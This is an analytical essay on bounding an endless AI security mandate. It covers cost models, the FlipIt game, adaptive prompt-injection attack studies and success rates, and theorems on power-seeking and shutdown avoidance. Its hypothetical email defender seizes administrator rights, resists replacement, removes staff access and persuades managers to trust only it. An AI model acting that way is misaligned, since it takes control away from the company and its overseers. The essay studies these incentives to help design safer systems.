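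For an endless mandate, the existence of a spending limit matters more than its exact percentage. Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spending is below the whole expected loss for every function that meets their conditions, and the counterexamples don't contradict this. But in the 2022 model, where a rational attacker also responds to incentives, the best spending can rise as high as the potential loss itself, which would be $1 million here instead of $400,000. That limit is still finite, so a defender that weighs costs against losses has a stopping point every year, as long as the company puts a finite price on a breach.

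At the optimal level of spending, the company still has a 20 per cent chance of a breach. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) points out that the original model is static, with constant parameters, and extends it to attacks that arrive in bursts. If the company faces the same choice every year and makes the best decision each time, it has about an 11 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a breach. It is therefore very likely to fail in its mandate even though it has spent its money sensibly. A company that gives instructions to keep the assistant secure for ever and to spend only what is worth spending will have to decide which instruction takes priority.

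### An endless contest at a constant cost

Another model drops the requirement that a breach never happen. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game with no final round, in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of something, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, which uses a fixed amount of resources. The defender might move by resetting the password or reinstalling the server, and the attacker moves by breaking in. Neither player sees the other's moves as they happen. Each player's score is the fraction of time in control minus the resources used per unit of time.

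In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals and start at a random moment. If the defender makes *a* moves a day at a cost of *c* each, and the attacker makes *b* moves a day, with *b* no greater than *a*, the defender's score is

1 − *b*/(2*a*) − *ca*

The middle term is the share of time the attacker has control. On average, a break-in happens halfway between two resets, so the attacker keeps control for half an interval.

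Regular resets can make attacking pointless. For example, a reset might use resources worth half a day of control to the defender, and a break-in might use resources worth five days of control to the attacker. If the defender resets the system slightly more often than every ten days, each break-in gains the attacker less than five days of control on average, so a rational attacker gives up. The defender then keeps control all the time, and the resets use resources worth about 5 per cent of that control.

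However, an attacker who discovers the schedule of regular resets can break in immediately after each one and keep control until the next. To deter this attacker, the defender must reset more often than every five days, which doubles the cost. A defender who resets every eight days would be safe against an attacker who doesn't know the schedule, but would lose control almost all the time to one who does. If the defender instead resets at unpredictable moments, still every eight days on average, knowing when the last reset happened does not help the attacker predict the next. By the formulas of van Dijk and colleagues, the defender then keeps control about 58 per cent of the time against the attacker's best response, at the same cost.

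The FlipIt game is probably the best argument that an endless security task can be bounded in the way that matters. The contest never ends and total spending has no limit, but spending per day is constant. The defender needs no long-term plan or memory, only a clock or a random number generator to time its moves. It also has no reason to move faster than is needed to deter the attacker, because that would only increase spending. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adds insiders to the contest, still builds on the periodic version of the game because it represents regular defensive checks well.

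FlipIt sets a weaker objective than never losing control. Its score is a long-run average, so the effect of a month under the attacker's control shrinks toward zero over time. This is reasonable for a server that is useful as long as it runs properly most of the time, but it is a poor measure for an assistant that can give away every invoice in one afternoon.

The model also assumes that each move restores full control and that costs stay the same. The company can restart its assistant from a clean copy every night, which removes any hostile instructions stored in its notes, but the copy has the same weaknesses. If the attacker's cost halves, the company must reset the assistant twice as often to deter attacks, so its daily cost stays constant only while the attacker's technology doesn't improve.

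### Whether the hazard is falling for AI systems

How fast defences against prompt injection are improving is an empirical question. If they improved fast enough to roughly halve the hazard every year, the company could have something close to lasting security by spending the same amount each year. Until 2025, many published results suggested that the problem was almost solved, because defences stopped nearly every attack in the standard tests.

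Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed that those tests were misleading. They tested twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. The defences ranged from extra instructions and special training to separate filters. Most of the original evaluations had used fixed lists of known attacks or generic automated ones. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using whichever of four kinds of attacker they expected to work best: one that used the model's internal calculations, one trained by reinforcement learning, one that ran an automated search, and more than 500 people in an online competition.

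Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, the majority of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The success rate against one model trained specifically to resist prompt injection rose from 2 per cent on the fixed test to 96 per cent. The most resistant of the four filters still failed 71 per cent of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

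The company cannot get a yearly hazard from these figures, because Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. But the results undermine the evidence that the hazard was low, because a run of 299 failed attacks means very little if the attacks come from an old list.

Another public competition came closer to measuring a rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on thirteen leading models. An attack usually counted as a success only if it caused a harmful action and left no sign of it in the model's final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

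For each model, the chance of success per attempt stayed about the same as attempts accumulated, and the participants did not run out of ideas. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.5 per cent would give an attacker a 39 per cent chance of at least one success in a hundred tries. Real attackers would probably do worse, since the participants could see the conversation in advance and knew which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn.

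Newer models were also harder to attack. When the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI responded by training a separate model to find weaknesses before wider release. By the autumn, recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed on less than 1 per cent of the attacks carried over from the public competition, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

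But attacks still succeed far more often when the attacker can adapt them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks. The original attacks succeeded on between 0.5 and 4 per cent of the tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise each attack up to 64 times, success rose to 31 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5, and between 79 and 95 per cent against the other five. Attacks that tried to make Sonnet 5 change something in an application succeeded 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those that only tried to influence its answer. For the email assistant, this suggests that a misleading summary is more likely than a forwarded invoice, at least with that model.

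The experiment by Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind is the most informative about hazard because it varies the strength of both the attacker and the defender. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make a model take some action, usually harmless, that is unrelated to the user's request. Groups of AI agents worked together on each attack. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the defending model resisted the attack.

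| Defending model | Weakest attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 attempts | Attacker equal to the defender, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 87% | 66% |

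Against the weakest attacker, the defenders improve from 17 per cent to 100 per cent. If attackers did not improve, the company could reasonably hope for a hazard that falls fast enough. But attackers improve too. Gemini 3.7 Flash held out in 79 per cent of scenarios against the weakest attacker but in only 31 per cent against the strongest. When each defender faces an attacker of its own strength, the defenders' success rate rises sharply, dips, and rises again. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but these results do not look like a hazard that halves at every step.

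Gemini 4 Argon also became more likely to fail on each attempt as the contest went on. It lost 13 of the 100 scenarios in the first 150 attempts, and another 21 by the time the attackers had used their full allowance of 320. The attacking agents presumably learned from their failures and shared what they found. The open-weight models in the study, whose parameters anyone can download, did far worse. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted the strongest attacker in only 1 per cent of scenarios.

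Google's researchers had switched off the Gemini models' usual protections, so a deployed product should do better than these figures. It may also be harder to get a model to steal invoices than to take a harmless action. Even so, the evidence gives the company no reason to expect the hazard to shrink towards zero while its spending stays level. It can probably keep the hazard tolerable by replacing the model and repeating the tests as attackers improve, but that spending will have to continue.

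Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should combine several layers of defence rather than rely on making the model itself more resistant. The Gordon–Loeb calculation suggests another reason to do this. If staff must approve every message to an unfamiliar address, a successful attack might cost the company $250,000 instead of $1 million. With the same 40 per cent vulnerability and the same returns on spending, the best amount to spend on further hardening then falls from $100,000 to zero, because even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar. A defender that weighs costs against losses would therefore stop spending on hardening, but one that maximises the chance of no breach would carry on as before, because it ignores the size of the loss.

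## When lasting maintenance rewards self-preservation and control

A defender that keeps testing and patching forever may waste money, but it becomes dangerous only if its task also gives it a reason to take control of the email system or stop the company from switching it off. Taking control requires effort now and helps the defender later, so its value depends on how much weight the defender's objective gives to later steps. The mandate to "keep the assistant secure" does not specify how much a month of security next year is worth compared with a month now.

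### Three ways to add up rewards

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe an objective as a reward at each step, plus a rule for combining the rewards into a single score. Under a finite horizon, the score is the sum of the rewards over a fixed number of steps, and whatever happens afterwards counts for nothing. Under discounting, a reward loses weight for each step it lies in the future. The score is

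*r*<sub>0</sub> + *γr*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*<sup>3</sup>*r*<sub>3</sub> + …

where the discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1. Under average reward, the score is the average reward per step as the number of steps grows without limit, so every step counts equally and no finite stretch of time matters at all.

With discounting, the weights 1, *γ*, *γ*<sup>2</sup>, … add up to 1/(1 − *γ*), called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at *γ* = 0.9 and 100 at *γ* = 0.99. An endless future at *γ* = 0.9 therefore has the same total weight as ten undiscounted steps. About 35 per cent of that weight lies beyond the first ten steps, so the effective horizon is not a cut-off.

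The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. Suppose *γ* is 0.999, which gives an effective horizon of 1,000 steps. If a step is one email and the company receives 500 a day, the defender looks about two days ahead. If a step is a day, it looks nearly three years ahead.

### What extra control is worth

Suppose the defender could obtain administrator rights over the whole email system. It would neglect its filtering while obtaining them, which would lose 20 units of value now, but the rights would improve protection by 1 unit at every later step.

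| Scoring rule | Value of the later benefits | Does control pay at a price of 20? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over *N* later steps | *N* | Only if *N* is more than 20 |
| Discounted, *γ* = 0.9 | 9 | No |
| Discounted, *γ* = 0.99 | 99 | Yes |
| Average reward over endless time | 1 per step, permanently | Yes, and at any other finite price |

The discounted benefits are *γ* + *γ*<sup>2</sup> + *γ*<sup>3</sup> + …, or *γ*/(1 − *γ*), which exceeds 20 when *γ* is greater than 20/21, or about 0.952. Below that threshold, the defender does better without the extra control, even if the mandate lasts forever. At *γ* = 0.9, twenty later steps of better protection are worth 7.9, fifty are worth 8.95, and an infinite number are worth 9.

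These figures show that a defender can have an endless mandate and still have a short optimisation horizon. With *γ* = 0.9, it has almost no more reason to seize control than if its job ended in fifty steps. However, the cap of 9 depends on how much control improves protection. If administrator rights improved it by 3 units per step, they would be worth 27, and the same defender would seek them despite its short horizon.

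Average reward removes the cap. Over *N* steps, a one-time loss of 20 lowers the average by 20/*N*, which approaches zero as *N* grows, while the benefit permanently raises the average by 1. The same is true of a one-time loss of 20 million.

This complicates the reassuring result from the FlipIt game, in which a defender could hold off an attacker for ever with a constant amount of effort each day. The defender took no extreme action because it could only reset the system. If it could also lock the attacker out permanently with one enormous effort, doing so would improve its score however large that finite effort was, because FlipIt uses a long-run average and the defender would no longer need to make any resets.

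An expected end date can shorten a defender's horizon as discounting does, but the defender may be able to postpone it. Suppose a defender earns 1 unit for each step it operates, without discounting, and believes it has a 10 per cent chance of being replaced before each new step. It expects 0.9/0.1 = 9 more steps, the same figure as for *γ* = 0.9 with no chance of replacement. The defender can't change a discount factor that designers have built into its objective, but if it can cut its chance of replacement from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, its expected future rises from 9 steps to 99. A company that relies on frequent replacement to keep a defender's horizon short may therefore give it a reason to prevent replacement.

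### What the power-seeking theorems prove

These sums concern one goal and one opportunity, whereas Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis covers a wide range of goals. For a long time people supported the thesis mainly with examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of it into mathematics. They used Markov decision processes, models with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities that taking an action in one state leads to another state. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies an action for each state, and is optimal if no other policy achieves a higher score.

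Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s*, they take the best score that an agent could achieve from there, subtract the reward for being in *s* already, and average the result over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the best achievable score and *R*(*s*) is the reward in the current state. The factor in front keeps power finite as *γ* approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

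The theorems concern what "most" reward functions favour. To test a claim, one shuffles a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. The claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever function one starts with, at least as many shuffles support it as oppose it. For example, suppose an agent can end up in shutdown or in either of two other states, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 distributed among them. An agent that maximises average reward heads for the state worth 3, which is shutdown in two of the six possible distributions and another state in the other four.

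Turner and colleagues prove two main results of this kind. The first is that, for every discount factor, an action tends to be optimal if the futures it allows include a relabelled copy of the futures the alternative allows. This requires strict symmetries that many environments lack. The second result needs much weaker conditions but applies only to agents that maximise average reward. These agents tend not to end up in any particular state that leads to no other. Shutdown is such a state, so most reward functions lead them to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, they would tend to avoid being caught immediately by a ghost, even though most of the reward functions don't resemble the game's actual score.

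The more widely applicable result therefore concerns the scoring rule under which permanent control is worth any finite loss. At the other extreme, an agent with *γ* = 0 maximizes only the reward of the next state. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, two actions that each lead to a single new state are equally likely to be best, however many options follow.

Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that agents with discount factors near 1 will accumulate resources at other people's expense. Their theorems assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment and acts optimally, and trained systems rarely do either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to a wide range of non-optimal decision procedures.

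### A discount threshold for avoiding shutdown

Developers don't pick reward functions at random, so a theorem about most of them may reveal little about a trained system. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training by considering every goal under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted the training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

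Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown once but can collect the reward for some other states repeatedly. Their proof compares shutdown with one such state, *X*:

1. They count the agent's expected visits to *X*, giving later visits less weight according to *γ*. Suppose this discounted count is more than 1.
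2. Suppose the agent's goal makes shutdown optimal. One reward for shutdown must then be worth at least as much as all the visits to *X*, so shutdown has a higher reward than *X*.
3. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly at *X* and the lower one only once by shutting down, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
4. Training never involved either state, so the swapped goal fits the training just as well as the original.

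For every state like *X*, each goal that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that opposes shutdown. With *n* such states, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is at least half of them with one such state and at least 90 per cent with nine.

The threshold applies to the count of visits to *X*, so the discount factor needed to cross it depends on how soon the agent can get there. If the agent can reach *X* on the next step and stay there, the count exceeds 1 for any *γ* above zero. If reaching *X* takes two steps, *γ* must exceed 0.5, and if it takes ten, about 0.82. These thresholds are far below the 0.952 for administrator rights because the agent gives up nothing to avoid shutdown in this model. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a similar threshold for an agent deciding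 whether to confront people who might shut it down. The agent gains from confrontation only if its discount factor is above a critical value, which depends partly on how much it loses by confronting them.

Krakovna and Kramar make the strong assumptions that the agent learns a goal, that training selects this goal at random from those compatible with training, and that the new situation does not lead back to any state the agent met in training. Email security would often break the last assumption because most new mail resembles earlier mail.

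### From theorems to real agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems threaten humanity. Like Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad distinguishes between power being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Thorstad adds that the threat to humanity depends on agents pursuing power so far that people permanently lose control.

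Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems don't show that a system would try to disempower humanity, though they would help to explain why a system already trying to do so would resist being switched off. The suggested link between the theorems and disempowerment is that agents want to keep their options open and so will take resources from people. Thorstad cites Gallow's reply that disempowering people might itself close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

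Another objection is that the number of states open to an agent is a poor guide to what it will do. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can move around, perhaps counting sheep, but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, which would give designers an easy way to neutralise dangerous agents. If that seems absurd, because a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states wasn't a good guide in the original argument either.

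Thorstad also asks why shuffled rewards should matter. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, whatever it would have done with different values. Shuffled rewards matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it isn't just luck that these values aren't reversed. Similarly, an AI system that has learned a reasonable amount about morality may be very unlikely to acquire most of the shuffled values.

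The Dreamland argument seems right about counting states. The argument about shuffles is less decisive against Krakovna and Kramar, who shuffle only the rewards that training left unconstrained. But they still assume that training chooses at random among the compatible goals, the sort of assumption Thorstad rejects. Thorstad's evidence that AI systems learn better values than a random choice would give is also limited. It includes GPT-4o's refusal, when asked, to infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research, but an answer in a chat is weak evidence of how an agent behaves during a long task.

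The theorems remain valid for the models they describe, and Thorstad doesn't deny that power helps with many goals. Tarsney reaches a similar position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but doubts that the claim predicts much, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

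Much of this dispute doesn't matter for the email defender, because the company knows roughly what goal it has assigned and doesn't need to ask what most goals would favour. It can work out whether control serves this goal, as in the example of the administrator rights, without shuffling rewards or counting states. Thorstad's point about other values still applies. A defender that also cared about the company's authority over its own systems would count taking unauthorised control as a further harm, perhaps one large enough to outweigh a benefit of 99.

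### Influence over people at short and long horizons

Making the defender's horizon as short as possible would remove the incentive to buy administrator rights for 20. But the defender could still improve its score by changing what people want or believe, which doesn't always take long.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses models in which a system's actions can change the preferences of the person evaluating it. They say a system has an incentive to influence someone if every optimal policy makes that person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether short horizons reduce such incentives, and Carroll and colleagues explain why each side had good examples.

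A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes fifty steps, a system trained on ten-step runs has no opportunity to learn how.

A longer horizon can also make it worthwhile for a system to influence people. In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. The running total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three, so influencing Bob is worthwhile only over three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple models in which a person's preferences can change once, irreversibly. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause the change.

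But a longer horizon can also remove an incentive to influence users, because the score then includes the later losses that influence causes. Clickbait wins more immediate engagement than an honest headline but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system that optimizes only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

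The email defender could go wrong with either a short or a long horizon. Suppose staff rate each warning as it arrives. A defender with a horizon of one step might describe every doubtful message as a serious attack, because alarming warnings make it look diligent. Staff would eventually learn to ignore its warnings, but that harm would fall outside its horizon. A defender that looked a year ahead would avoid exaggerating, but it might find it worthwhile to spend months persuading managers that only it could be trusted with the mail server. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. A short horizon protects the company against slow schemes, but the company still needs another safeguard against quick ones.

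### Why people may want systems that look far ahead

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers short-term, or "myopic", objectives as a way to make power-seeking less likely. Systems with long horizons have more time to gain and use power. They also have more reason to make temporary sacrifices, such as behaving well until they are deployed. A myopic system has much less time, and less reason to keep power after using it. Carlsmith adds that a very capable system could still do a lot of harm in a short time. Even if short horizons are safer overall, companies may not choose them.

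Carlsmith expects demand for systems that aren't myopic because people and institutions have long-term aims, such as running factories, managing scientific experiments and achieving political goals, and will probably want to automate this work. Myopic systems could handle parts of it, including writing long-term plans, while people made the decisions that connect the parts. But as AI systems become faster and more sophisticated, waiting for people would slow the work down, and competition would push companies to automate those decisions too. Carlsmith also doubts that developers can reliably produce myopia, because training on tasks with many sequential steps may well teach a system to look ahead even if nobody intends it to.

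Email security seems to fit this argument, since adaptive attackers make a defender that looks ahead more valuable. But a myopic system could test the assistant every week against the strongest attacks available and report the results. Carlsmith is cautious about a related inference, noting that people have often wrongly assumed that AI would need the same abilities humans use for a task. People will certainly want lasting security, but how much they want a defender with a long horizon depends on how much worse the myopic alternatives are.

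### Keeping one condition true

Most of the well-known stories about dangerous AI involve accumulation, such as making more money or more paperclips, but maintenance has a natural ceiling. If the defender earns 1 unit for each step without a breach, it can never earn more than 1 unit per step, so control can help only by making a breach less likely.

The hazard at each step limits how much a defender can gain from extra control. Suppose the first breach ends all further reward. With a hazard of *h* per step and a discount factor of *γ*, the later steps are worth *x*/(1 − *x*), where *x* = *γ*(1 − *h*). Under perfect security, they would be worth *γ*/(1 − *γ*). The difference is the most a defender could gain from any amount of extra control.

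| Hazard per step | Most that control can add, *γ* = 0.9 | *γ* = 0.99 | *γ* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 50 | 909 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 9 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 0.009 | 1 | 91 |

With a discount factor of *γ* = 0.99, giving up 20 units of reward for perfect security makes sense if the hazard is 1 per cent but not if it is 0.1 per cent. So the better the existing protection, the less reason this defender has to seek control. Accumulation has no such limit. If a system is trying to make money and its investments grow by 2 per cent per step, the same discount factor gives it no reason to stop reinvesting, because 1.02 × 0.99 is more than 1.

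This advantage of maintenance goals is real, but it depends on discounting. With average reward over endless time, a hazard of 0.01 per cent is as bad as one of 1 per cent, because either makes an eventual breach certain. The average reward is then 0, compared with 1 under perfect security, so the defender would use any finite amount of resources to eliminate the remaining risk. A modest goal with a very long horizon can therefore be as demanding as an ambitious goal.

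A goal that needs few resources may still need a lot of control. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight, which is a maintenance goal, but not for handling objects. They still learned to lock blocks in place as barriers. They also locked away the ramps, which were of no obvious use to them, because the seekers could use ramps to get over the barriers. The hiders did better when their opponents had fewer options, even though each game was short and the agents were not planning years ahead.

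Threats to a company's email assistant include employees who approve requests carelessly and administrators who change its settings. A defender could make the mailbox safer by taking away their access. This would use almost no computing power or money, but it would leave the company with less control over its own email.

Being switched off may also count as a threat. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a goal requires a system to keep operating for some time, an early shutdown makes the system less successful by definition, whatever its other goals. Whether the email defender has such a goal depends on what earns the reward. If it earns 1 unit only for each step on which it is running and the mailbox is secure, being switched off could lose it up to 99 units at *γ* = 0.99. If it earns the unit whenever the mailbox is secure, no matter who protects it, the defender loses only the difference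 between its own protection and its successor's.

That difference can be small. If an equally good successor takes over immediately, the loss is zero, and if the mailbox goes unprotected for three steps without lasting damage, the loss is less than 3. A successor that earns 0.01 units less at every step reduces the discounted total by about 1 unit at *γ* = 0.99, but under average reward, even this decline would justify giving up any finite amount of reward to prevent the change. A better successor would reverse the incentive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under certain conditions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers the outcome without it, and try to cause shutdown if it prefers the outcome with it. A defender that cared only about the mailbox and expected a better replacement would therefore want to be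 replaced.

Unlike most other maintenance, security work gives the company a reason to want the defender to resist some attempts to switch it off, because an attacker who wants to get into the mailbox has good reason to disable the defender first. The defender must therefore tell genuine orders to stop from forged ones. If such orders can arrive as text, it faces the same problem as the assistant it protects.

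## Dividing an endless mandate into finite jobs

The incentives to seize control or resist replacement arise when one system is responsible for the company's security far into the future. The company could avoid these incentives by never giving any system the whole mandate. It could order a week of testing, then a repair, then a check of the repair, and keep ordering such jobs for as long as it uses the assistant. The company itself would remain responsible for its long-term security.

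### Drexler's finite jobs

Drexler answers most examples of apparently endless work by dividing it into finite jobs. He separates providing a service from developing a system to provide it, and says that both tasks have to finish without undue cost or delay. He then lists the work that surrounds a service, such as asking users what they want, configuring and upgrading systems, supplying resources and monitoring quality. He describes all of it as "bounded in scope and duration". In his view, even improving a system at its task is bounded, because developers can ask for the best design that given machines can find in an acceptably short time.

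The company's mandate divides up easily on this pattern.

| Job | When it is finished |
|---|---|
| Check a message | The filter has passed or blocked it |
| Test the assistant | The tester has run 1,000 simulated attacks |
| Repair a weakness | The attack that exposed it no longer works |
| Train a new version | The training budget is spent |
| Review the logs | The reviewer has reported on last month's mail |

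A system that runs 1,000 simulated attacks and then stops has little use for administrator rights after that. Drexler also keeps security services separate from the software they protect. These services guard a program against tampering but let its owners upgrade or replace it, so they don't have to preserve the program as it is.

Drexler accepts that the whole collection of services may still tend to survive and grow. People keep software that is useful to them, and revenue from services can pay for more machines. He calls such tendencies tropisms, like a plant's growth towards light, and compares them to the tendencies of an economy, which has no will.

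Security work is harder to divide than the table suggests because somebody has to choose the jobs. A translation system never has to decide what to translate, since customers bring it each new text. But nobody brings the defender its next attack to study, at least until an attack has succeeded. Keeping the assistant secure therefore includes deciding what to test, how often to test it and which weaknesses to repair.

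### Security services that never stop

Drexler's own plan for protecting the world from dangerous AI includes work that doesn't end. He imagines people using superintelligent services to build defences so strong that hostile AI agents could exist without being able to take over. First, AI systems would compete to invent attacks and defences in simulations designed to favour the attackers. People would then deploy the best defences, with ample resources, before they needed them. Both jobs can end, but the plan also requires the "ongoing application" of surveillance, to track what untrustworthy actors could physically do, and of security measures to stop them.

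Surveillance is consistent with finite jobs if it divides into shifts that each follow a settled procedure. Preparation is supposed to make that possible by giving the defences a large enough margin that running them is routine and nobody has to keep redesigning them under attack. Drexler therefore relies on a period of what he calls "unopposed preparation", in which the services exist before the dangerous agents do.

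In an online discussion of his report, a critic asked where this period would come from. Drexler argues that powerful services can come before powerful agents, but the critic expected someone to connect the services into an agent almost as soon as they were available. The critic added that the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready would be reason enough for many people. A more sympathetic reader suggested Drexler might reply that the services could already do anything the agent could, so an agent built in a hurry wouldn't be capable enough to take over. The critic answered that, if so, it was hard to see why Drexler discussed special defences against agents at such length.

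The sympathetic reader then gave a different reason to expect a delay. Existing training methods produce systems that optimise over limited periods, and it was unclear how to use them to build a very long-term planner. The reader also conceded that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough that everyone should accept his position. The critic seems right about this gap, since showing that services can come first doesn't show how long the delay will last.

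The company with the email assistant has no such interval. Attackers are already sending hidden instructions, and they can use many of the same models the company uses for testing. The company has to design its defences while it operates them, so it can't count on finishing the difficult part first.

### Whether policing divides into subtasks

Another participant in the discussion doubted that services could enforce rules against dangerous AI, since an "AI police" built from services might be less effective than one made of agents. The reply was that watching surveillance footage for rule-breaking is a bounded task, and people are already automating it with bounded systems. The participant then asked who would deal with threats that got past the surveillance.

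The person defending the services model admitted that such work was less clearly bounded. They hoped to split a task that seems to need a goal-directed agent, such as "be the police", into subtasks that no longer look agent-like. This depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people can break complex thinking into small pieces that separate workers can handle without seeing the whole.

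The email assistant shows the limits of such a split. Suppose an attacker spreads one hidden instruction over three messages in two months, each harmless on its own. A service that checks one message at a time will pass all three. The company can add a service that searches the last two months of mail for related fragments, which is also a finite job. But someone has to think of adding it, and it will miss fragments spread over three months.

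The company could turn even this search for gaps into a job by having a system spend a week looking for attacks that its other services would miss. The job would end after a week, whether or not the system had found every gap. Dividing the mandate therefore limits time and resources but leaves the objective as open-ended as before. The doubter's question still matters, because threats get past surveillance when the company has not yet ordered a job that covers them.

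### A finite plan at every step

For decades, control engineers have run endless processes by solving a series of finite problems. In receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, a controller measures the current state of a plant and works out the best plan for the next *N* steps. It carries out only the first step, then measures and plans again, so each plan covers *N* steps however long the plant runs.

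Dividing an endless task into finite plans can fail badly if the controller ignores what happens after each plan ends. Suppose a plant's temperature is *x* degrees off target, and the error doubles at every step unless the controller applies a correction *u*. The next error is then 2*x* + *u*. Each step adds a penalty of *x*<sup>2</sup> for the error and *u*<sup>2</sup> for the effort. A controller that plans one step ahead cannot change the present error, and the next error falls outside its plan, so it minimizes its penalty by doing nothing. It does the same at every step, so the error grows without limit.

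Engineers can prevent this with a terminal cost, a penalty on the state in which the plan ends. If the penalty is *p* times the square of the next error, the controller minimises *u*<sup>2</sup> + *p*(2*x* + *u*)<sup>2</sup>. The best correction is −2*px*/(1 + *p*), which leaves an error of 2*x*/(1 + *p*).

| Terminal weight *p* | Next error | Error after five steps, starting from 1 degree |
|---|---|---|
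| 0 | 2*x* | 32 degrees |
| 1 | *x* | 1 degree |
| 4.24 | 0.38*x* | 0.008 degrees |

The last weight, exactly 2 + √5, equals the total penalty incurred by controlling the plant optimally forever from an initial error of 1 degree. The controller still plans only one step, but the penalty at the end of that step accounts for the penalties from all later steps.

David Mayne and colleagues set out general conditions for this kind of stability in a survey in 2000. Engineers first find a safe region around the target and a fallback rule that keeps the plant inside it. They then choose a terminal cost that falls, each time the plant follows the fallback rule, by at least what that step costs. The proof compares one plan with the next:

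1. The controller finds its cheapest *N*-step plan that ends in the safe region. The plan's total cost, including the terminal cost, is *V*.
2. The controller carries out the first step, which costs *ℓ*.
3. It could now keep the other *N* − 1 steps and add one step of the fallback rule at the end. The added step costs no more than the resulting fall in the terminal cost, so this plan costs at most *V* − *ℓ*.
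4. The controller's new best plan is at least as cheap. The total cost therefore falls by at least *ℓ* at every step.
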